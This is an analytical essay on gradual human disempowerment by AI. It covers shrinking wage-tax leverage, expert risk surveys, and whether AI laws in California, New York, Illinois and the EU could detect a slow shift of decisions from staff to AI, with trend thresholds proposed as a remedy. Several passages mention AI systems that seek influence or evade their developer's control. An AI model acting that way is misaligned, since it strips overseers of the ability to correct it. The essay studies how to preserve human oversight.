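Suppose an insurer employs 100 claims clerks at $60,000 a year, and the government collects 30 percent of their pay in taxes. The insurer replaces 80 of them with an AI system that costs $10,000 a year for each job, which saves it $4 million a year. If the clerks find no other work, the government loses $1.44 million a year. A 20 percent tax on the insurer's extra profit brings back $800,000. The government would have to tax that profit at 36 percent to recover the whole loss.

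The government can therefore keep its revenue, but the money now comes from the insurer's profits instead of the clerks' wages. The table shows the same change for a whole country whose national income stays at $100 billion.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wages | $60bn | $20bn |
| Profits | $40bn | $80bn |
| Tax on wages, at 30% | $18bn | $6bn |
| Tax on profits | $8bn (at 20%) | $20bn (at 25%) |
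| Total revenue | $26bn | $26bn |
| Share of revenue from wages | 69% | 23% |

Every worker still has a vote, but workers as a group have lost some of their other ways to pressure the government. If a tenth of them emigrated in protest at a rigged election, the government would lose about 2 percent of its revenue in taxes on their wages, compared with about 7 percent before the change. A general strike would also do less damage than before.

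Kulveit and colleagues compare an AI-funded government to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people's work. Citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the ruler can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. An AI-funded government might likewise have less reason to listen to its people. If it also paid them an income to replace their lost wages, they would depend on the government more than it depended on them.

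The evidence from oil states is mixed. In "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that these countries differed in many other ways. They followed individual countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make them more autocratic. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that oil began to hold back democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil industries. Even on their account, oil mainly helps existing autocracies survive. Norway, for example, was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and is still one.

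The comparison with oil-rich states may understate how much influence people would lose, because their rulers still need human soldiers and officials, whereas AI might eventually replace many of them. But it may also overstate the loss. Oil usually belongs to the state, while AI profits go to companies, so a government that lived on taxes from those profits would depend on the companies and their shareholders. Workers would lose influence, but some of it would pass to other people, so the result might be a concentration of power rather than a loss for humanity as a whole.

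Retired people complicate the argument. Most no longer work, and as a group they receive more from the government than they pay in, yet politicians hesitate to cut their pensions because so many of them vote. Votes can evidently protect people whose work nobody needs. But pensioners live in countries that still depend on other people's work, and most workers hope to draw a pension one day. No country has yet tested whether votes would protect people if hardly anyone's work were needed.

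### Lost influence or weakened resilience?

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes another slow route to catastrophe in "Two Types of AI Existential Risk" (2024). Under her accumulative hypothesis, AI causes many separate harms, none catastrophic by itself, which gradually weaken society until some event makes it collapse. Her "perfect storm" scenario combines manipulation, cyberattacks and other security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights.

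Suppose a country can survive any one of three major shocks in a year, such as a banking crisis, a power failure or a disputed election, but not two. If each has a 10 percent chance of happening and they are independent, the chance of two or more in the same year is 2.8 percent. If AI raises each chance to 20 percent, the chance of collapse rises to 10.4 percent. The country's risk nearly quadruples, but an agency that watches only one of the shocks would see only a doubling.

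Gradual disempowerment concerns people's influence over society, whereas Kasirzadeh's hypothesis concerns society's resilience. A society could collapse in the way she describes while people were still firmly in charge of it. The society that Kulveit and colleagues fear might be rich, orderly and almost free of crime, but its citizens could no longer change its course. Backup generators and better bank security would help guard against collapse but do little to preserve people's influence.

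An earlier version of both accounts appears in "What Failure Looks Like" (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure. A police force might use it to reduce the number of reported crimes, for example, without making anyone safer. As more of society pursued such targets, people would gradually lose the ability to steer it. He added that training might also produce systems that seek influence, which could end in a sudden breakdown. Christiano's scenario begins with a technical fault that leads systems to pursue the wrong goals, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even without such a fault.

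### Would people push back?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who lose economic power may not be able to use the state to win it back, because institutions can influence each other in harmful ways as well as helpful ones. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to shape laws and public attitudes to smoking, and firms that profit from replacing people could do the same. Using a healthy institution to repair a failing one can also create a new weakness. If the state protects people's incomes, they have more to lose when it stops responding to them. The state could also protect culture by controlling what AI systems may publish, but this would give it power over what voters read.

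Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh's account and this one include only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss leads to further losses. He argues that they depict a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". In practice, people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so a trend may split, reverse or change suddenly. They may also act on a forecast before it comes true. If enough customers believe a sound bank will fail, their withdrawals can ruin it. Similarly, fear of AI could cause political upheaval well before AI has replaced most workers.

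A simple model with hypothetical rates shows why this objection matters. Its index of lost influence runs from 0 to 100. New uses of AI add 3 points a year, and past losses add another 5 percent of the current total each year by making further losses easier. If protest and regulation remove 10 percent of the total each year, the loss levels off at 60 points, but if they remove only 4 percent, the index reaches 100 in about 29 years. Neither account estimates these rates, so we can't tell from either whether the loss would level off.

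Jedlička is right about that gap, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They ask whether people would notice the change and coordinate to stop it, and answer "not necessarily". They also propose limits on what AI may decide or own, though they warn that firms and countries would have a growing incentive to evade them. Their deeper worry is that resistance depends on people being needed. London's dockers won sixpence an hour in 1889 because ships sat waiting to be unloaded during their strike. If machines could have unloaded the ships, the strike would have put much less pressure on the employers.

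Past protests can't settle the dispute, because they took place when employers and governments still needed people. They do give reason to expect serious resistance in the early years, while workers and voters still have most of their leverage. The fourth premise plausibly describes how influence spreads, but nobody has shown that the reinforcing effects would be stronger than the opposition.

### Ownership, law and loyal AI

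People might keep their influence by owning the machines that replace them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership could keep people rich, but they distinguish wealth from influence. Suppose that people own half of a country's wealth, and AI-run firms that no person owns hold the other half. All wealth earns 20 percent a year. The firms reinvest everything, but people spend a quarter of their return, so their wealth grows by 15 percent a year. After 30 years people are 66 times richer, but their share of the country's wealth has fallen from 50 to 22 percent.

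Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment." They use "absolute disempowerment" for a worse case, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities. My example depends on letting firms own themselves, which a legislature could forbid.

If human shareholders owned every firm, the reinvested profits would belong to them too. But most people own very little. The poorer half of American households holds about 2.5 percent of household wealth, so ownership would mainly preserve the influence of the rich.

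Even large owners can lose power when an economy changes quickly. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, and many of their families stayed wealthy for generations, so the precedent fits relative disempowerment much better than absolute disempowerment.

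The economist Robin Hanson put more trust in law, arguing in "Prefer Law to Values" (2009) that people should care less about whether robots share their values than about whether robots obey the law. He reasoned that robots would need laws to keep the peace among themselves, and that seizing people's property would put those laws at risk. This is a reasonable argument for expecting some protection, but governments have often taken property from weak groups while continuing to protect everyone else's. Kulveit and colleagues add that people currently write, interpret and enforce the law. If AI systems took over that work, the law might become too complicated for people to use without AI help.

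A third hope is that everyone will have a capable AI system that is loyal to them. Christiano explored a version of this in "The Strategy-Stealing Assumption" (2019). If people start with most of the world's resources, and their AI systems are as capable as any others, those systems can copy whatever strategy a rival uses to gain influence, so people should keep roughly the share they started with. Christiano also listed many ways this could fail. For example, some strategies might work only for those who don't care about human welfare.

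Ten perfectly loyal advisers would not have saved the pasture on loyalty alone, because each would have told its family to add a cow. They could have helped if they had also made it easy to negotiate and enforce the ban that all ten families wanted. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates and better bargaining tools, among other measures, but they do not think making each system obey its user is enough.

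Kulveit replied to his critics more generally in a 2025 essay, "Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches". He complained that people often solve the problem in one place by moving the hard part somewhere else. For instance, they expect the state to fix the economy without explaining what will keep the state responsive. This objection is fair against any single remedy but less convincing against several together, because broad ownership, enforceable rights and loyal AI might each cover some of the others' weaknesses.

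### What 272 experts thought

Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to judge 24 risks from AI over the next five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. One of the risks was loss of human agency and autonomy, which covers both people delegating key decisions to AI and AI making decisions that reduce human control. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and 127 of them claimed expertise in this one.

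Loss of agency ranked outside the top five risks, both by severity and by how often experts named it as a top concern. If governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from loss of agency by 2030 at between 5 and 10 percent. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy. The experts were more worried about the concentration of power, giving it an 11 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with those efforts and 18 percent without them.

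These figures are weak evidence about gradual disempowerment in particular, because the category also includes personal harms. One expert based his rating partly on suicides among people who relied on AI for emotional support. Five years is also a short time for a slow process. One expert named loss of agency as a top concern because he expected people to neglect it during those years, which might be the best time to prevent the worst outcomes. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their severity scale may suit security threats better than gradual social change. They also warn that specialists in a risk often give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.

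The experts disagreed about who should prevent the loss. One held users primarily responsible, because they choose what to delegate, while another blamed developers, whose designs determine how much people can still decide. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, suggests that safeguards on AI models may not be enough to solve problems caused by the replacement of human labour, and mentions competition policy and labour protections as possible additions.

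### Would people accept the whole bargain?

Absolute disempowerment clearly fails the endorsement test, since hardly anyone would agree to a future in which they couldn't afford food. Whether relative disempowerment fails is less clear. Suppose voters could either double their incomes in ten years but permanently lose the power to change how AI-run institutions work, or keep that power and see their incomes rise by only 20 percent. Some would choose the doubled income, particularly if they felt they had little influence to begin with, while others would refuse to give up that power for any amount of money.

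Kulveit and colleagues compare this possibility to the experience of the Indigenous peoples of North America. Many Indigenous artists have better tools and larger audiences than earlier generations had, yet their cultures are marginal in the countries around them. Indigenous peoples did not freely choose that combination, and their artists' success doesn't mean they would have.

Waiting to ask people afterwards would also be risky. If AI systems produced most of the news, entertainment and advice, they would help form the preferences people used to judge the result.

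The answer matters most if people can't reverse their delegations, as the fifth premise claims. A single firm can rehire its clerks, but it may go bankrupt if its competitors don't do the same, and after twenty years there may be no trained clerks to hire. Governments could become harder to challenge too. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and the security forces held back. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Kulveit and colleagues fear that an automated security force would not hold back, and might stop such a march before it began.

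No society has been through this process, so the claim that it would be permanent is a conjecture. But if it were permanent, people would have lost the ability to change course, though they never decided to give it up. That would be a harm even if they were content with their incomes.

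## Can AI policy aimed at particular harms detect slow shifts?

Current AI laws would mostly fail to detect a slow shift from human to AI decisions unless the shift made the decisions noticeably worse. American state laws on the most advanced models focus on disasters. The European Union's AI Act will produce records that could reveal a shift, but it assigns nobody to compare them over several years.

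Suppose a benefits office decides 100,000 claims a year, and an AI system recommends a decision on each one. Over five years, the share of recommendations that staff leave unchanged rises from 20 to 90 percent, and nobody reports an incident. The system may have become so accurate that staff rarely need to correct it, or staff may have stopped reading the files. A good rule would at least require someone to find out which explanation is correct.

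Harm-by-harm policy sets a separate rule for each identified kind of damage, such as fraud, discrimination or a catastrophic accident. These rules often use an event threshold, which a single incident of a given size meets. A trend threshold is met when a measured total or rate of change passes a set level, whether or not there has been an incident. For example, a hospital uses an event threshold if it investigates every death during surgery, and a trend threshold if it investigates whenever its yearly death rate passes 2 percent.

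### How three states define a catastrophe

California's law on advanced AI, *California SB 53* (2025), applies to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that such a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". In that incident, the model must do one of three things:

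- give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The benefits office falls outside this definition. It is a customer, while the law's duties apply to developers, and its system may not use a frontier model. A lack of human oversight counts only if the model also does something like stealing. If similar systems across the country underpaid 2 million people by $600 each, the loss would total $1.2 billion, but a lawyer would struggle to call the underpayments a single incident.

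New York and Illinois copied the definition almost word for word. New York's version is in the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final text of the state's RAISE Act, and Illinois's is in the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The three laws differ more in what they require afterwards.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
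| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must a catastrophe come from a single incident? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| State's yearly reports begin | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Those reports must cover | Incidents | Incidents and other relevant developments | Incidents and other relevant developments |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

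These laws could still reveal some slow changes. Large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around the people overseeing it. Delegation has grown fastest inside AI companies, so an official who read several years of summaries might notice that staff were checking less. But the summaries are confidential, and nothing requires the companies to report how much work they delegate.

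California also guards against one kind of policy drift. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must consider every year whether the definitions of a frontier model and its developers still fit the technology, but it isn't required to review the definition of catastrophic risk. The agencies in New York and Illinois have more freedom, because they can recommend any change to their laws and must report "any developments relevant to the purposes" of those laws. An official in either state could use that report to warn about weakening oversight, but would have no figures from benefits offices without persuading someone to supply them.

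The Illinois audit is the most demanding of these requirements. According to WSGR Data Advisor, Illinois is the first state to require an audit in an AI law. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, can't have a financial interest in the company, and checks whether the company follows the law and its own safety framework. The audit could reveal that a developer had promised to track its staff's oversight and then stopped. It wouldn't cover the benefits office, because the auditor examines the developer, not its customers.

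### What would the European Union's AI Act record?

The *EU AI Act* (2024) fits the benefits office much better. It puts duties on organisations that use AI, including public authorities, as well as on the companies that supply it, and it classes AI systems that assess people's eligibility for public benefits as high-risk.

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and the article specifically mentions the danger of automation bias. The office must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. An inspector could therefore ask why staff now change only one recommendation in ten. But that rate wouldn't by itself put the office in breach, and no particular rate obliges the inspector to ask.

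Article 27 comes close to providing a baseline. Before a public body first uses a system like this one, it must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, describe how staff will oversee the system, and send the results to the national regulator. It must update the description if it thinks the facts have changed. But the act doesn't require the office to estimate how many recommendations staff will change. If the office had put that figure at about 80 percent, it would have had to correct it long before the fifth year. A statement that a caseworker reviews every recommendation could stay formally true while the reviews shrank from twenty minutes to twenty seconds.

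Article 72 requires suppliers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and to check that it still complies with the act, including its rules on oversight. If the office shares its data, the supplier could see the proportion of unchanged decisions rise year by year, but it would probably take this as a sign that its product was working well.

The European Commission could make that figure routine without a new law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for suppliers' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. The Commission could use the template to ask how often people change the system's output, and to ask suppliers and offices to keep the yearly totals. The act requires a system's logs to be kept for only six months, so without those totals the office may have no record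 of the first year by the fifth.

The act's definition of a serious incident is wider than the American ones. It covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also covers breaches of European laws that protect fundamental rights, which can happen without any accident. Suppose a court found that the office had discriminated against disabled claimants for years because staff accepted whatever the system recommended. The supplier would then have to report a serious incident, but only after somebody had discovered the discrimination.

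A claimant might expose the shift by suing. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions that have legal effects on people and rest solely on automated processing. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. A claimant could make the same argument about recommendations that staff accept 90 percent of the time, using that rate as evidence. The argument might fail, because national law can authorise automated decisions if it includes suitable protections.

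The July amendment also strengthened some potential watchdogs. National bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can request documents held by the AI regulator without waiting for an incident. Where necessary, the regulator must obtain more from the supplier or the office. This may be the best chance under the act for someone to notice the shift, provided the body thinks to ask and the office has kept the figures.

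The act has separate rules for the general-purpose models on which many such systems run. These rules define a systemic risk as one that comes from the most capable models, can spread widely, and has a significant effect on the European market because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition doesn't require a single incident or a minimum number of deaths, so a gradual loss of human control over public services could fall within it.

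Much depends on the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The benefits office could shut down its system at any time, but it might have nobody left who could decide the claims. The code also tells developers to look for other systemic risks, such as concentration of power and harm to democratic processes. A developer could study delegation across thousands of customers, which no single office can do, but it would have to decide for itself that the subject was worth studying.

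Most of these protections don't apply to the office yet. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to take effect in August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The rules for general-purpose models are already in force, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the amendment didn't suspend them. The 2024 text gave public authorities' existing systems until August 2030, so an office that began using AI in 2025 could complete its five-year shift before it had to comply.

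Supervision may also be split. If the office bought its system from the company that made the underlying model, the EU's AI Office would supervise the supplier and a national regulator would supervise the office. The amendment requires the two to cooperate. But in British Columbia, the office that sold gas rights and the commission that approved the wells each thought the other was looking after the treaty.

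### Why lawmakers prefer to name the harm

Policy aimed at particular harms has a good defence, similar to Popper's case for fighting one evil at a time. People can prove a particular harm, and a court can remedy it. An underpaid claimant can show her payslips and recover the money. If she complained that people in general had less influence over the benefits system than they had five years earlier, a judge would have trouble saying who had broken which rule, or what to order.

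Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how a particular harm can expose a broader shift away from human judgement. From 2015 the government estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings by averaging their yearly income, and from 2016 it largely stopped having staff check the results before demanding repayment. The method used simple arithmetic rather than AI, but it replaced human judgement in much the same way. It produced false debts for people whose earnings varied. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato was unlawful, and it later repaid about A$750 million. Winning the case did not require a theory of human oversight. But the concession came three years after most of the checks had ended, and the errors were unusually obvious.

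Slow erosion may also show up as ordinary errors, which existing rules can catch. How reliably this happens depends on whether the AI is better or worse than the staff it replaces. The table shows how many claims the benefits office would get wrong each year, if staff are wrong 3 percent of the time and the AI settles a typical mix of claims.

| Claims the AI gets wrong | When it settles 20% of claims | When it settles 90% of claims |
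| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 3,400 | 4,800 |
| 3% | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 2,600 | 1,200 |

If one wronged claimant in ten appeals and wins, a system less accurate than the staff would raise the number of successful appeals from 340 to 480 a year. A tribunal or an auditor would have a fair chance of noticing the increase. With a system as accurate as the staff, successful appeals would stay at 300 a year, and with a more accurate one they would fall from 260 to 120. In these last two cases, nobody could tell from the appeals record that people had stopped making the decisions.

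Defenders of harm-by-harm policy can reply that this is right, because claimants are no worse off and may be much better off. There is also no agreed standard for how much delegation is too much. Tax authorities already process many simple returns without human review, and few taxpayers want that review back. A legislature that capped automated benefits decisions at 60 percent would have no research to justify that number over 40 or 80.

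That reply leaves out the office's ability to cope when something changes. Suppose the supplier triples its price, or a new benefits law causes the system to make mistakes. If the office still has staff who can decide claims, it could take the work back for a few months. Without such staff, it would have to pay the higher price or keep making the mistakes. Losing them therefore leaves claimants more exposed, but no harm-based rule applies because the claimants have not yet been harmed.

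The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for handling such problems gradually, in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners who bought electric motors gained little until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, which took a generation. Narayanan and Kapoor think that organisations will likewise need years to work out where AI can be trusted, and that much of people's work will become supervising it. They recommend resilience over policies that depend on one forecast being right. Resilience here means policies that limit damage and help society recover whatever happens, such as reporting incidents, building technical expertise in government, and protecting the press and the labour market.

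If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, five years would give appeal tribunals, auditors and journalists time to learn from ordinary mistakes. Delegation in programming and AI research has moved much faster than that, though a benefits office may be slower. The weakness of relying on gradual adaptation is that people adapt only to changes they notice, and they tend to miss slow ones. Resilience also requires some way to tell whether an organisation still has it. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to gather better evidence about how people use AI, so their argument supports measuring delegation more than it supports relying on incident reports alone.

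Sahoo (2026) gives a much gloomier account in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. He argues that institutions spend their money and their best analysts on visible crises, and so gradually lose the people who could have spotted slower problems. The institutions then rely more on AI, which further weakens human judgement. In his simulations, an irreversible loss of human capacity occurred after 15 to 20 years. Letting people contest AI decisions and reserving some attention for high-impact problems only delayed that loss to 25 to 35 years.

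Those dates have little value as forecasts, because Sahoo assumed the rates and thresholds that produce them. He also assumes that institutions follow the same incentives for decades without correcting themselves. His point about attention is more useful. An agency that must deal with incident reports within days will probably put off studying trends if that work has no deadline. Sahoo proposes giving long-term work its own protected budget, which makes sense even if the simulation is wrong.

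### Choosing what to measure

The share of decisions that nobody changes is easy to count but hard to interpret. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) proposes recording how much of a task people hand over, what they do to check the result, and whether they take control back. A benefits office could publish how many claims it gave to the AI, how often staff opened the supporting documents, and how often they reversed a recommendation. If reversals fell while staff opened as many documents as before, the system had probably improved, but if both fell, somebody should investigate.

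Chiatti and colleagues have not yet tried this method. They based it on an experiment in which 56 people, mostly computer science students in Milan, each looked at seven AI answers to questions about short videos. After each answer, participants chose what they would do on a similar task in future. They chose to use the AI and check it 59 percent of the time, to reject its help 29 percent of the time, and to delegate fully 12 percent of the time.

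But the students' choices moved towards delegation as the session went on, even after the researchers adjusted for how much the students trusted the system. The odds of choosing a more trusting option rose by about 22 percent with each task (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 45 percent), so they roughly tripled between the first task and the seventh. This is weak evidence about offices, since the session was planned to take 15 minutes and the students only stated what they would do. The researchers also can't tell whether growing familiarity or tiredness caused the shift. Still, the shift suggests that a single survey of how people use AI could soon be out of date.

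Reviewing totals has limits too. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that checking each of an AI agent's actions defeats the purpose of using an agent, while reviewing overall patterns is too coarse because some cumulative harms become clear only afterwards. They recommend that people set the agent's rules in advance, including when it must hand a case to a person, then inspect what it did and revise the rules. The benefits office might require the system to refer to staff any claim from a homeless person and any refusal that would leave a family without income.

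This would suit the office better than asking staff to approve 100,000 recommendations. But the list of cases that people decide can shrink one item at a time. If the office took homeless claimants off the list in the second year and families in the fourth, because the system had handled both groups well, each change would look reasonable. The office should publish the list and the number of cases it covers every year, along with its other figures.

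None of these records shows whether staff could still do the work themselves. To find out, the office could have staff decide 200 random claims each year without seeing the AI's recommendation, then compare their decisions with an expert panel's. If the claims were independent, two such yearly samples would give the office about an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90 to 80 percent. The same claims would also show whether the AI is more accurate than the staff. The test would have to start early, because if the office waited until the fifth year, it would have no first-year result for comparison.

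### Against last year or against the first year?

Suppose the share of claims settled by AI rises by the same amount every year. An official could compare each year's share with the previous year's or with the first year's.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settled by AI without change | 20% | 34% | 48% | 62% | 76% | 90% |
| Points above the previous year | | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
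| Points above the start | | 14 | 28 | 42 | 56 | 70 |

If the rule is to investigate any rise of more than 15 points in a year, the official will never investigate. If it is to investigate once the share is more than 30 points above its starting level, she will do so in the third year, when a person still changes 38 percent of claims. Both limits are arbitrary, but an arbitrary limit does less harm if exceeding it leads to an investigation instead of a ban. She might find that the system is excellent and that staff still pass the unaided test. She could then set a new limit and publish her reasons.

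Legislators could also schedule a review, but scheduling one doesn't guarantee that it will be serious. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires the US Congress to meet every six months to consider ending each national emergency. Congress ignored that duty for more than forty years, and presidents have renewed the Iran emergency, which President Carter declared in 1979, every year since. A review has more force if the permission expires without it. For example, the office's authority to let AI settle claims could lapse after five years unless the legislature renewed it after comparing figures from the first and fifth years. This would be an endorsement test, though legislators might still renew the authority without much thought, particularly if the office had no staff left to do the work another way.

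### A trend threshold at Anthropic

Anthropic has already had to apply a trend threshold to itself. Its safety policy includes one for AI-accelerated progress, in which AI speeds up AI development. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects a large enough acceleration, even if nothing has gone wrong.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that discussed the acceleration. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and concluded that it understated how much progress had sped up. METR then published its own estimate, based on the company's internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. On 10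 November, five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It had decided this "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

This case shows that a trend threshold can work without an accident. Someone had defined a worrying trend, METR, an outside organisation, had enough access to challenge Anthropic's account of it, and Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold. The timing doesn't prove that METR's criticism caused the announcement. The definition also included expected acceleration, without which Anthropic would have had a reason to wait for more evidence.

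The public still has to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it thought the details could help other developers go faster. That may be true, but without the evidence outsiders can't judge how far past the threshold the company is. The threshold also measures the speed of research rather than human oversight, and a company could double its speed while its staff checked the work more carefully than before.

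American law might give such thresholds some force. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer writes a trend threshold into its framework, California could penalise it for ignoring the threshold, even though the law's definition of catastrophe refers to a single incident. In Illinois, an auditor would also check whether the developer followed its framework. But the developer chooses whether to include a threshold, and it can change the framework later as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

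### Who could stop the next step?

Once officials judge an office by a number, its managers have a reason to manipulate it. If the office needs to show that staff still change the system's decisions, they can correct the spelling in a letter and record the claim as changed. Counting only changes to eligibility or payment would prevent this, but staff could then alter payments by a few cents. A strict cap on the share of decisions left unchanged would be worse. If the system made 100,000 decisions a year and was right 99 percent of the time, an office required to change 40 percent of them would have to change at least 39,000 correct ones.

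The unaided test is harder to game, because an independent body can choose the claims and the panel. It also takes fairly little staff time for a large office. If each of the 200 claims takes an hour to decide and the panel spends another hour on it, the test needs 400 hours a year, about a quarter of one full-time job. A small office that decides 2,000 claims a year needs the same 200 for an equally precise result, and that equals a tenth of its caseload. Small offices could pool their samples, but a good average might then hide one office where nobody can do the job any more.

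Authority is harder to supply than information. Environmental regulators needed somebody to count the total, limit it, take responsibility for it and stop the next step. Under the AI Act, several bodies could count the office's delegated decisions, but none has to limit them. A national regulator can order the office to fix a breach of the act, but a rise from 76 to 90 percent isn't a breach in itself.

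A legislature could fill this gap with a fairly modest rule. Once the share of claims settled by AI rose 30 percentage points above its starting level, the office would have to publish the results of a test of how staff perform without AI. If staff failed, the office could keep using AI for the claims it already handles, but couldn't extend it to new kinds of claim until they passed. Claimants would still get their money on time, and a named official could refuse the next small expansion of AI use. The finance ministry would probably object, because it would have to pay for training that showed no benefit in most years.

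A rule for each office would still not limit AI use across the country. Suppose a country has 50 equal-sized offices, and each may let AI settle up to 60 percent of its claims. If ten offices use AI to that limit at first and all 50 do so five years later, the national share rises from 12 to 60 percent without any office breaking the rule. The developers in the marsh stayed within their limits in the same way. A parliament would need the national figure every year, and a deadline for voting on it, to decide whether it wanted that outcome.
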